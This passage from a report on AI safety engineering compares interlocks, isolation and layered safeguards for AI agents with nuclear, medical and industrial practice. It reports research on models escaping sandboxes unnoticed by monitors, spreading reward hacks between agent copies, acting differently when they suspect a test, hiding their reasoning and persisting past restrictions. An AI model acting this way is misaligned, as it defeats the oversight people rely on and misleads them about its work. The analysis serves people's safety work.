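A user who approves an agent's request looks a little like the second person in the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, since the agent can't carry out the action alone. But the nuclear rule requires the second person to know the task, and an agent's user often can't tell what a command will do. The user also set the task and wants it finished, so the user is a rather poor independent check.

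The volume of requests makes this worse. Anthropic estimates that developers responding to permission requests make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. Brewer's warning that checkers seldom expect to find errors applies even more strongly to someone who has just approved 50 harmless requests in a row.

Adding a person to an automatic reviewer may also achieve less than one would expect. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. If the testers had refused those 116 at the same rate as the rest, they would have refused about 16, but they refused six. Together, the person and the reviewer would have blocked 943. The testers seem mostly to have caught commands that the reviewer would have blocked anyway.

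A closer equivalent to the nuclear rule would require approval from a second engineer who did not set the task and holds a separate credential. This approval would be needed only for rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting a live database, and the database would block the deletion unless both people had authorised it. An agent could still try to persuade both of them, but one person's careless approval would no longer be enough to delete the database.

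## Physical isolation and hard-wired limits

Interlocks, permission limits and approval all keep a connection between the agent and the forbidden action, and rely on something along it to block the action. Engineers can also build the system without that connection.

A laboratory at Duke University uses both operating limits and physical isolation on one apparatus. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write and run its own code for a trapped-ion experiment. A filter first simulates each script and blocks it if any operation would exceed a device's limits. The filter also refuses every command to a device that releases oxygen gas and runs on high voltage. The power supply for the oven that provides the trap's atoms is outside the control system, and the agent has no interface to it.

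The gas device's safety depends on the filter, which Wang and colleagues designed for an agent that makes mistakes. When they attacked it with 1,932 scripts, it rejected every command that openly exceeded a limit, but some deliberately evasive scripts got through. The oven's safety doesn't depend on the filter, but it does depend on people leaving the oven disconnected. The laboratory can give the agent more instruments by adding their tools to the filter's settings, and someone could later add the oven for convenience.

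### Degrees of isolation

Isolation comes in degrees, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the AI system can still affect | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Software separation on a shared network | Whatever the separating software lets through | A flaw or a wrong setting |
| One-way data flow out of the plant | People who read its advice | A return channel that someone adds |
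| No network | Its own computer, and any machine wired to it | A new cable or a carried file |
| No connection to machinery | People who read its advice | Someone connecting it |
| Limits built into the machinery | Anything within the limits | Physical changes to the machine |

Software separation is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to get wrong. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. Equipment can enforce one-way flow much more firmly, for example through an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

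Built-in limits protect against commands that have already reached the machine. They come last in the table because they work regardless of who or what sent the command, including a person or a faulty program. But they don't prevent harm that falls within the limits, so they can't replace isolation where even a normal movement would be dangerous.

One machine can combine several degrees of isolation. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran a machine that coats glass with very thin layers of metal and carbon. The agent's commands go through a workstation that can start a coating run. The workstation can read the state of the vacuum system but can't command it, because a separate controller runs the vacuum system.

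### One bad command at the Advanced Photon Source

The Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois produces intense X-rays for experimental stations called beamlines. Its staff already use AI agents to run scans and analyse data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) describes their approach. The staff treat an agent as a fallible operator and never as a safety controller, because it may misread a limit stated only in its prompt.

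Du and colleagues want firmware (software stored in the device) or the facility's control software to enforce travel ranges, speed limits, shutter interlocks and command-rate limits. Where that isn't possible, they accept ordinary code in the agent's tools.

Suppose a detector can safely travel 500 mm along a rail, and an agent that has confused two units asks for 900 mm. With every recommended layer in place, the request would go roughly like this:

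1. The agent's software asks the operator to confirm the move. The operator is busy and approves it.
2. The tool that moves the detector checks the position against a permitted range. This should end the matter, but suppose a programmer typed in the wrong range.
3. A gateway between the agent's computer and the control system lets the agent write only to named channels. The detector's channel is one of them, because the task needs it, so the request passes.
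4. A lock lets only one user at a time command the instrument. If someone else's scan were running, the request would fail or wait. Nobody else is using it, so the request passes.
5. The control software or the motor's firmware compares 900 mm with the travel limit and refuses. The request fails closed, and the detector doesn't move.

The operator can override the agent at any point, and the facility's existing machine-protection systems keep their authority over everything else.

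Only three of the five layers (the operator, the tool and the final limit) could have caught this mistake. The gateway protects equipment that the task doesn't need, and the lock prevents collisions between users. None of the five would necessarily stop a move to 400 mm when the scientist wanted 40 mm. Such a move would waste time on a heavily used instrument but wouldn't break anything.

Limits on single commands also do not prevent damage that builds up through many small steps. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts an industrial air-drying plant under limits on how much it can change per hour and in total, with a required wait between changes. Before accepting a command from the agent, the software also checks whether a person has recently changed the plant.

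At many Argonne beamlines, a queue can serve as the lock. It has a single slot for operations, so a command to move something during a scan can't run. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the queue can't detect commands that bypass it, such as an operator moving a motor by hand. They also acknowledge that the tool server they describe for it doesn't require human approval, so if the agent's own software doesn't require it either, the agent moves hardware without review.

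The accelerator that feeds the beamlines is harder to isolate. Every beamline depends on its single control system, which has a few million channels and no natural place to divide it. Du and colleagues describe the solution as "gated write authority rather than isolation". Agents mostly read data, and the software checks any command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. The agents run on a platform called Osprey, which makes human oversight of their plans optional (*Osprey*, 2025). So isolation is weakest in the part of the facility where a mistake could disrupt the most people's work. Argonne compensates by confining the agents' actions to well-defined measurement procedures, which seems sensible, but this is a policy that managers can relax.

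### Recommendations and measurements

Du and colleagues mostly make recommendations. They describe working agents, including one that found a boundary in an image of a sample and started a scan at its centre, but they don't report how many commands the limits blocked or whether any bad ones got through. The shared hub at the centre of their design does not exist yet. The paper is useful evidence of what experienced operators of expensive equipment consider good practice, but not of how well that practice works.

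In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the approach at the same facility. They gave each of four models 50 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe motor commands. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, and every model failed at least once. Nine of the 15 were single moves too large to be safe. When ordinary code enforced the same rules, no dangerous command got through.

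The zero is almost true by definition, as it was for the guardrails that Hong and colleagues tested. The 15 failures are more informative, because they show that instructing a good model is a poor substitute for a limit. But Tripathi and colleagues used a simulated controller, so the result doesn't show how real limit switches or firmware would perform.

Penkov and colleagues worked with a real machine. Its interlocks apply to the agent through the same path as to the operators' control panels, so the agent cannot take any action that the interlocks forbid to a person. Nobody has tested these protections against a deliberate attempt to defeat them.

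Their experience also shows that a stop command can be less useful than it looks. Aborting a run started a shutdown that took about 30 seconds, but the software reported success as soon as it accepted the request. An open dialog box could stall the shutdown until someone closed it. In another case, the software silently discarded a command, so the agent could treat a power supply as on when it was off. A person who can stop the system therefore also needs a reliable way to see whether it has stopped.

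### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents provide stronger evidence for hard-wired limits. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

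Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, after an operator quickly edited the treatment settings. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not detect changes. One part of the machine then used the new settings while others still used the old ones, and the software had no check for the mismatch.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing settings, which triggered the error. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so no patient was at risk.

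The two machines differed in other ways, but accidents rarely provide a more controlled comparison. The interlocks on the Therac-20 worked even though nobody knew what they were protecting against. Optimists need AI safeguards to work the same way, since nobody can list all the ways a model might go wrong.

The interlocks also hid the error. Staff in Chicago had been dealing with blown fuses since they got the machine and had no obvious reason to warn anyone. Companies that use agents could make the same mistake if they treat each blocked command as a nuisance that the interlock has already dealt with. Repeated blocks may be the only warning that a model is behaving badly, and its next deployment may not have the interlock.

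In its 1983 safety analysis of the machine, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. This figure resembles the limits that weapon designers use, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for it, and the analysis had left out programming errors. After the accidents, AECL had the code inspected. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the inspection found no faulty path in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy. But the code was too complex to give high confidence, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The argument for such interlocks is stronger for a language model, which is far harder to inspect than a 1980s control program.

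The history also complicates premise 3 of the optimist reply, that safeguards work for AI as they do in other hazardous industries. In *The Therac-25*, her review of the field 30 years later, Leveson (2017) found that software was often replacing hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons, and that it often controlled the hardware backups that remained. An AI company that copied average industrial practice might therefore end up with fewer hard-wired limits than the Therac-20 had.

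### Government advice on industrial control

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries issued joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment such as dams and water-treatment plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre in collaboration with the other seven agencies, is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. The agencies give this advice because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information. They hold humans responsible for physical safety.

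The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant. They note that language models typically run on a company's business networks, possibly on exported data, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. They advise companies to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

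The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a fail-safe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should also define how poor performance must get before this happens. A return to manual control works only if the staff can still run the plant by hand, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill. Staff would probably need to practice regularly without the AI.

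Argonne's agents have more direct control over equipment than most language models would have under this advice. But the two approaches share the same central principle, since at Argonne the limits rather than the agent determine what is safe. Research instruments also differ from a city's water supply in how much harm a mistake can do.

The advice is voluntary and includes no test results or data on how many plants follow it. Suppliers can also undermine it, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which could open a path the plant's engineers never planned. The agencies suggest that plants ask suppliers whether a product can run on site or without continuous internet access, and negotiate control over when to switch off the AI features.

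### What isolation costs

Most people use language models that run in networked data centres, so complete isolation is rare. For physical safety, where a model runs matters less than where its output can go. A model in a distant data centre can read exported plant data and send advice to an office screen without being connected to the pumps. A model that operates the pumps needs some connection to them.

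Running the model on site removes the outside connection. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a microscope-control system with a language model on a local workstation, and it still calls for hardware interlocks as a separate layer. But a model that fits on a workstation will usually be less capable than the best commercial ones. Argonne's instrument computers typically sit on an isolated private network, and Du and colleagues recommend models reachable from that network, either the laboratory's own service or a local model. However, one of their agents sends images to a supercomputing centre through a computer with public network access. Such exceptions may each be reasonable, but someone has to track them.

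How much isolation reduces an agent's usefulness depends on whether the agent needs to act. One agent at Argonne searched two years of archived records to find which of the accelerator's beam-position monitors failed most often, and staff used the result to plan repairs. It could have done this with a one-way copy of the records. An agent that focuses an X-ray lens has to move the lens, so isolating it would defeat its purpose. A reasonable policy is to isolate agents that only need to read data and rely on built-in limits for those that have to act.

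An isolated system can still cause harm through the people who read its output, even if the output isn't meant to persuade them. When Tripathi and colleagues asked models to compare two calibrations, some returned a complete report, with a table of results and file sizes, although no analysis had run. A limit on a motor would not catch a made-up report. Their software now withholds an answer if the model tried to use a tool and nothing ran, but a scientist may still rely on an analysis that ran and was wrong.

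Independent measurements help with this problem. In Penkov and colleagues' study, a person entered every measurement used to judge the agent's mirrors, and the agent could not change them. The first mirror's layer spacing was 20% off target, although the agent's recipe had passed the machine's safety checks. After two rounds of measurement feedback, the error fell to 0.79%. The agencies advise plant operators to check AI output against other sensors, such as vibration or temperature readings, and against their own senses. These checks take time, and an operator who has seen the AI be right for months will be tempted to skip them.

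## Why independent safeguards multiply, and when they stop doing so

No interlock, permission limit or human check works every time, so engineers put several between a hazard and an accident. How much each extra safeguard helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the others.

### The formula from process safety

Chemical and fuel companies estimate accident rates with a method called layer of protection analysis. They start with the rate *D* of dangerous events and multiply it by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand:

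accident rate = *D* × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>k</sub>

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) applies this to a fuel depot like the one at Buncefield in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded. In the example, the depot fills tanks 50 times a year and operators connect the wrong tank once in 200 fills, so this mistake happens about once every four years. It causes an overflow only if three safeguards also fail: an alarm that the control room answers, a check by a worker in the field, and an automatic cut-off. Each fails one time in 10, so the mistake leads to an overflow about once in 4,000 years.

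The result changes if the cause is a stuck fuel gauge. The alarm relies on the same gauge, so Chambers sets its failure probability to 1. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of the British regulator where Chambers works, requires each safeguard to be independent of the other safeguards and of the event that started the problem. Independence from that event matters a great deal for AI, because the model that issues a dangerous command may also be able to influence the safeguards.

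Chambers also adds up the contributions from all five causes of an overflow. The total requires a further safeguard that fails no more than about once in 220 demands. An analyst who looked only at the worst single cause would have accepted one failure in 60 demands.

### Two thousand commands a year

Suppose a company runs 10 million coding-agent sessions a year, and in 2 of every 10,000 sessions the agent issues a command that would destroy live data. The company has three safeguards. A restricted credential fails to stop the command 1 time in 100, an automatic reviewer misses it 1 time in 10, and a delay that lets staff cancel deletions fails 1 time in 100. These numbers are illustrative, but the reviewer's miss rate is close to the 11% Anthropic measured for its own reviewer.

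If the safeguards fail independently, all three fail together once in 100,000 demands. The accident rate is then

2/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 2 in a billion sessions,

or one accident in 50 years. None of the three safeguards is especially good, so this is an impressive result, and it is the main reason to expect ordinary safety engineering to work on AI.

Now suppose 1 in 1,000 of the destructive commands comes from a model that acts strategically and defeats all three safeguards together. Each cause gets its own row, following Chambers.

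| Cause of the command | Commands a year | Chance that all three safeguards fail | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error or overreach | 1,998 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Strategic action | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The company now expects about two accidents a year instead of one every 50 years. Nearly all the risk comes from two commands out of 2,000, so improving the safeguards against ordinary mistakes would hardly change the total number of accidents.

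This is why premise 2, that models in tool-like deployments rarely act strategically against a constraint, carries so much of the optimist argument. If *s* is the share of destructive commands that come from strategic action, the accident rate is

*D* × [(1 − *s*) × *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *s*].

The two terms in the brackets are about equal when *s* is 1 in 100,000, or 2 strategic commands per billion sessions. The company could therefore ignore strategic action only if "rarely" meant something like that rate. Even if OpenAI's monitor misses nothing, its record of no top-level alerts is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 in 10 million runs, which is 75 times the 2-per-billion rate. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record.

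A strategic model might not defeat every safeguard every time. If it had a 50% chance of defeating each of the three independently, it would cause one accident every four years, still over 12 times as many as ordinary mistakes cause. Strategic action would cause far fewer accidents if the model couldn't influence one of the safeguards. For example, if the restricted credential still failed only 1 time in 100 against a strategic model, strategic action would cause one accident in 50 years, even if the model always defeated the other two safeguards.

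The same reasoning helps a company decide which safeguard to add. A fourth safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 would barely reduce accidents if the strategic model could defeat it along with the rest. One with the same failure rate that the model couldn't influence would bring accidents back down to about one in 50 years.

### Common cause in weapons

Weapon designers face the same problem even without a strategic opponent. Their one-in-a-million limit on accidents depends on two subsystems failing independently, each no more than 1 time in 1,000. If a shared cause had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of defeating both, the combined risk would be about 11 times the limit.

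The Sandia report *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011) gives an example with two pumps, at least one of which has to run. Each pump has a 3% chance of failing on its own, and there is a 2% chance that a common cause stops both. The chance of losing both is 2.1%. Treating each pump's total 5% chance of failure as independent would give 0.25%, about an eighth of the correct figure.

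An average failure rate can hide whether failures share a cause. Darby considers 1,000 weapons that each have a 10% chance of failing to work. If they fail independently, about 100 will fail, and the chance that 130 or more do is roughly 1 in 770. If the 10% instead comes from a single flaw they all share, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 fail. Testing one weapon at a time would give the same failure rate in both cases.

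The usual remedy is diversity, such as driving one pump with a motor and the other with steam. Darby warns that true diversity is hard to achieve, because two different pumps may still share a maintenance crew or sit in the same room when it floods. Similarly, a company might buy its agent and its reviewer from different AI developers, yet both might depend on the same misleading log file. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven methods for making models themselves safe across seven ways they can fail, because combining methods that all fail under the same conditions would protect no better than using one.

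Sandia's engineers try to make safeguards independent from the start. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) lists ways to do this, including using different materials, kinds of energy and design teams, and having separate reviewers search for hidden connections between the designs.

Independence is harder to arrange when a safeguard has to recognise what a person intends. In the earlier paper on independence, Brewer calls for at least two distinct human actions, and for separating the signal that opens a strong link from the rest of the weapon in function, time and space. Brewer also suggests testing this separation by asking which parts of the system someone would have to modify if the signal changed, since any such part has some connection to the signal.

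A company could ask the same question about the code that approves a deletion. If changing the code would mean updating a file that the agent can read, the approval is not independent of the agent. The test is less helpful against persuasion, since an agent that can talk to the approver may get a genuine approval for a bad reason. Brewer's rules are mainly meant to keep the signal from arising by accident, such as from a burning cable, which can't persuade an approver.

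Brewer adds that people tend to overestimate how independent redundant checks are. One reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they know an extra safeguard exists. For example, a factory may speed up production after hiring more inspectors. Similarly, a developer who turns on an automatic reviewer and then gives the agent production credentials may end up no safer than before.

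### What persistence does to a small number

The formula treats *D* as a fixed rate of dangerous events, each of which tests the safeguards once. But an agent that keeps trying places a new demand on the safeguards with each attempt. A barrier that fails at random 1 time in 1,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent tries.

An agent that learns from refusals will get through sooner. Suppose 1 of 1,000 routes is open. An agent that picks routes at random, sometimes repeating one, has a 63% chance of finding the open route within 1,000 tries. If it never repeats a refused route, it has the same chance after 632 tries and is certain to succeed by the thousandth. If each refusal lets it rule out half of the remaining routes, it needs about ten tries.

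An average can be misleading here too. "Fails 1 time in 100" might mean that a credential works unpredictably, or that 1 deployment in 100 has a credential with the wrong permissions. In the second case, the credential blocks every attempt in 99 deployments and fails every time in the other one. Finding and fixing that deployment would help far more than slightly improving all 100.

The simplest defence is to limit the number of tries. If the software ends a run after three refusals, a barrier that fails 1 time in 1,000 lets something through in about 0.3% of persistent runs. A strong link works somewhat like this, since a single wrong pattern locks it. However, the limit has to apply to the agent's whole task, not just to one session. An agent that can start 1,000 sessions with three tries each has about a 95% chance of getting through.

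### What testing can prove

A company could try to avoid all these assumptions by testing the complete system. The rule of thumb that bounds OpenAI's alert rate also applies to these tests. If the combined safeguards fail on each demand with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent demands is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

To support a failure probability of one in a million, the illustrative company therefore needs about three million demands without a failure, and those demands must resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Its agents issue 2,000 destructive commands a year, so reaching three million would take 1,500 years, and testers would have to stage nearly all of them.

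Testing each safeguard separately seems to take far less testing than checking the combination directly. To show that the safeguards fail no more than 1 time in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the company needs roughly 300, 30 and 300 demands without a failure, or 630 altogether. To show directly that the combination fails no more than 1 time in 100,000, it needs 300,000. The company skips the other 299,370 tests by assuming that the safeguards fail independently, and the 630 tests do little to check that assumption. The assumption seems to have failed in Anthropic's approval experiment, where people and the automatic reviewer tended to miss the same commands.

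Sandia can't verify its numerical requirements by testing alone either. Brewer's 2018 slides estimate that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one subsystem meets its limit of 1 in 1,000, and only for one set of conditions. Sandia therefore describes its numerical requirements as "asserted". It bases the assertion on designs that follow from basic physics and chemistry, together with limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. Since 1968, a separate department with its own funding and management has had the job of challenging these assertions. An AI company could set up a similar department fairly easily, but it couldn't base its safety claims on basic physics and chemistry as Sandia does.

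Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have spent decades assessing software for systems such as aircraft flight controls. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they point out that a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failure. A year without failure is therefore decent evidence about the next year but very weak evidence about the next 50. They consider it simplistic to multiply failure probabilities because they see no practical way to confirm that failures are independent.

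*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) still favours layered safeguards. It argues that adding a second, differently built component surely makes a system more reliable, but that it is very hard to know by how much. A company may therefore be much safer with three safeguards than with one and still be unable to justify claiming a rate of one accident in 50 years.

They also think that attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and other black-box tests, give "very low confidence". They propose instead a thoroughly checked guard outside the model, much like an interlock. They prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and they consider that a much stronger argument than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. The AI equivalent would be an agent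 with no way to reach the live database.

Testing a guard of this kind is also more informative than testing a model, because engineers can combine the tests with knowledge of how the guard works. But guards can still miss hazards that their designers overlooked. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to incomplete or mistaken requirements, and none to software that failed to meet its requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, a company can build a guard that blocks every deletion but fail to consider leaks.

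*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), their short position paper, goes further and urges people to engineer systems that use AI safely instead of trying to align models. This supports premise 3 well where a company can say what the system must never do. They concede that correct behaviour is not easy to specify or check for agents that do general computer work, and that checking it will probably involve more AI. They want those AI checkers to be different from the model they monitor and demonstrably more reliable.

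The advice to stop aligning models goes too far if a model can influence several of the safeguards around it. In the illustrative company, making strategic commands ten times rarer would cut accidents almost tenfold, while adding another safeguard that the model could defeat would not reduce them. Bloomfield and Rushby also treated superintelligence as a remote concern, which was easier to defend in 2025 than it is at the end of 2026.

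### Copies of one model

A company that runs thousands of agents usually runs thousands of copies of one model. Like Darby's weapons, these copies share any design flaw, but they can also read one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested whether bad behaviour passes from agent to agent. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents could submit honest code anyway or stop and report the problem, but they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

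If the copies failed independently, seeing a teammate cheat would not affect whether another copy cheats. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap could arise because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems may be easier to cheat on. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid planted the record, and adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

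Luna's high starting rate of 44% was partly due to a shared instruction. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. In a team condition without that sentence and with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Neither group had a cheat to copy. One ordinary sentence in a standard prompt can act as a common cause of cheating across every session that uses it.

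A rejected cheat could still lead other agents to cheat. In one experiment the reviewer was another copy of Luna, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. This counts in favour of AI reviewers, since sharing a model with the workers did not make the reviewer lenient. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves, nearly all after seeing it marked as rejected. A safeguard can therefore block a bad action and still leave behind an example that leads to more bad actions for it to catch.

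Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

There were real limits to the spread. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. In a separate test, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so starting new sessions may remove most of the effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. (Vaid notes that an older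 Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model in someone else's study, so the ranking may depend on the setting.)

The experiments don't show how often such episodes occur in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and all the tasks were programming problems that no honest solution could pass. A Google DeepMind case study partly addresses the first limitation, because nobody planted the exploit. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working together on 71 open problems when one found a flaw in the grading system. The exploit spread through a shared library and later through direct messages.

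For a company, this means dangerous commands may arrive in bursts. The illustrative 2,000 a year average five or six a day, which a small team could check before the deletions take effect. If a single bad example set off several hundred in an afternoon, the team would probably miss some, and this common cause would make the delay fail more often than 1 time in 100 just by creating too many demands at once.

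Warnings from honest agents can help, but mostly if they come early. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. In DeepMind's swarm, some agents objected to the cheating and had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but no one was actively monitoring it.

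## Capability thresholds that would end the transfer

A safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 against this year's model may fail far more often against next year's, even if the safeguard stays the same. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company can no longer rely on a safeguard, and different safeguards have different thresholds. The online shop's refund agent can only submit an order and an amount, so its $5,000 daily cap would hold even if the model became very good at breaking into computers. The same improvement could matter a great deal for a coding agent that runs its own programs on a company's network.

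### Able but unwilling

To get past a safeguard, a model has to try and it has to succeed:

P(gets past) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

A company can be safe either because its model rarely attempts something dangerous or because the model rarely succeeds. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of tests by AISI, gives an example of a model that often refused but was able to succeed. AISI asked models to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier.

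If Mythos 5.2 refused about as often in that sandbox as in the others, roughly 0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16% of its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. An older model that tried every time and succeeded in 15% of attempts would have had nearly the same overall record. The older model's operator could attribute that record to a sandbox that usually holds, but the operator of Mythos 5.2 would have to attribute it mainly to the model's refusals.

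AISI ran this test on a pre-release version with its protections switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes. The refusal rate is also only a rough guide to how inclined the model is to escape, because a model that refuses when a researcher asks might still try unprompted.

Inability is usually easier to establish than inclination. A tester can give the model every tool and ask it to try its hardest, and if it still fails, a tempting situation probably won't change that. The model could underperform on purpose (sandbagging), but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses this as a separate threat. Inclination depends much more on the situation. Mythos 5 began an attack in 83% of replays from one point in a transcript, and no average over ordinary use would have predicted that.

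Companies also rely on inclination in other areas. Most bank clerks could steal, but few do. Banks still screen and audit their staff, though, and one clerk's dishonesty is little evidence about the next clerk, whereas thousands of copies of a model share the same inclinations. A deployment can therefore still be safe just after a model crosses a threshold, but for the affected safeguard, premise 3, about safeguards outside the model, now depends on premise 2, that models rarely act against their constraints.

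### From persistence to hidden reasoning

Six capabilities seem most likely to push safeguards past their thresholds.

| Capability | Assumption it breaks | What fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence over long tasks | A dangerous event tests each safeguard once | Barriers that fail at random |
| Finding and using software flaws | The model can't break the software that contains it | Software barriers on shared networks |
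| Telling a test from real use | Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | Evaluations before release |
| Reasoning without a visible trace | A monitor can read what the model plans | Monitoring of written reasoning |
| Persuading the approver | The approver judges the action independently | Approval that relies on the agent's explanation |
| Writing or maintaining safeguards | The safeguards are independent of the agent | Code review and automated tests |

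Persistence gives a barrier many more chances to fail. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting past restrictions. AISI saw similar persistence in a security test that a configuration mistake had made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Persistence is probably the easiest of the six to counter, because software can end a run after a few refusals, but it makes most of the others more dangerous.

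The evidence on software flaws is stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models and concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Its practical advantage in finding flaws is less clear, because companies were also spending much more on the search and earlier models were already good at it. The advance in exploiting known flaws may be the one that matters for a software barrier, since company networks often contain known flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force companies to repair flaws much faster.

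By September 2026, the claim of inability had become even harder to defend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Anyone who gives such a model a general-purpose computer on a shared network should assume that it could get out if it tried. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, warns against relying on sandboxing alone. A small checker that accepts only an order and an amount gives the same model much less to exploit.

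A model's ability to tell a test from real use weakens the evidence that companies use to decide which barriers they need, though it doesn't defeat any barrier directly. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation included a statement that the model might be in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding agent.

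Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, and breaks one in 10% of its other runs. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 10% of real ones, testers would measure a violation rate of

0.2 × 10% = 2%,

while customers would experience

0.9 × 10% = 9%.

These numbers are invented, and a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. A model that wrongly suspects a test during real work is also dangerous, because it may treat real systems as part of the exercise, as Claude did in several of the security incidents.

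On hidden reasoning, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In one of its measures, 凤凰网 reports, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. As models need to write down less of their reasoning, a monitor that reads it will miss more. A monitor can still check actions, but a written plan may reveal a problem before the agent acts.

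### Persuading the approver

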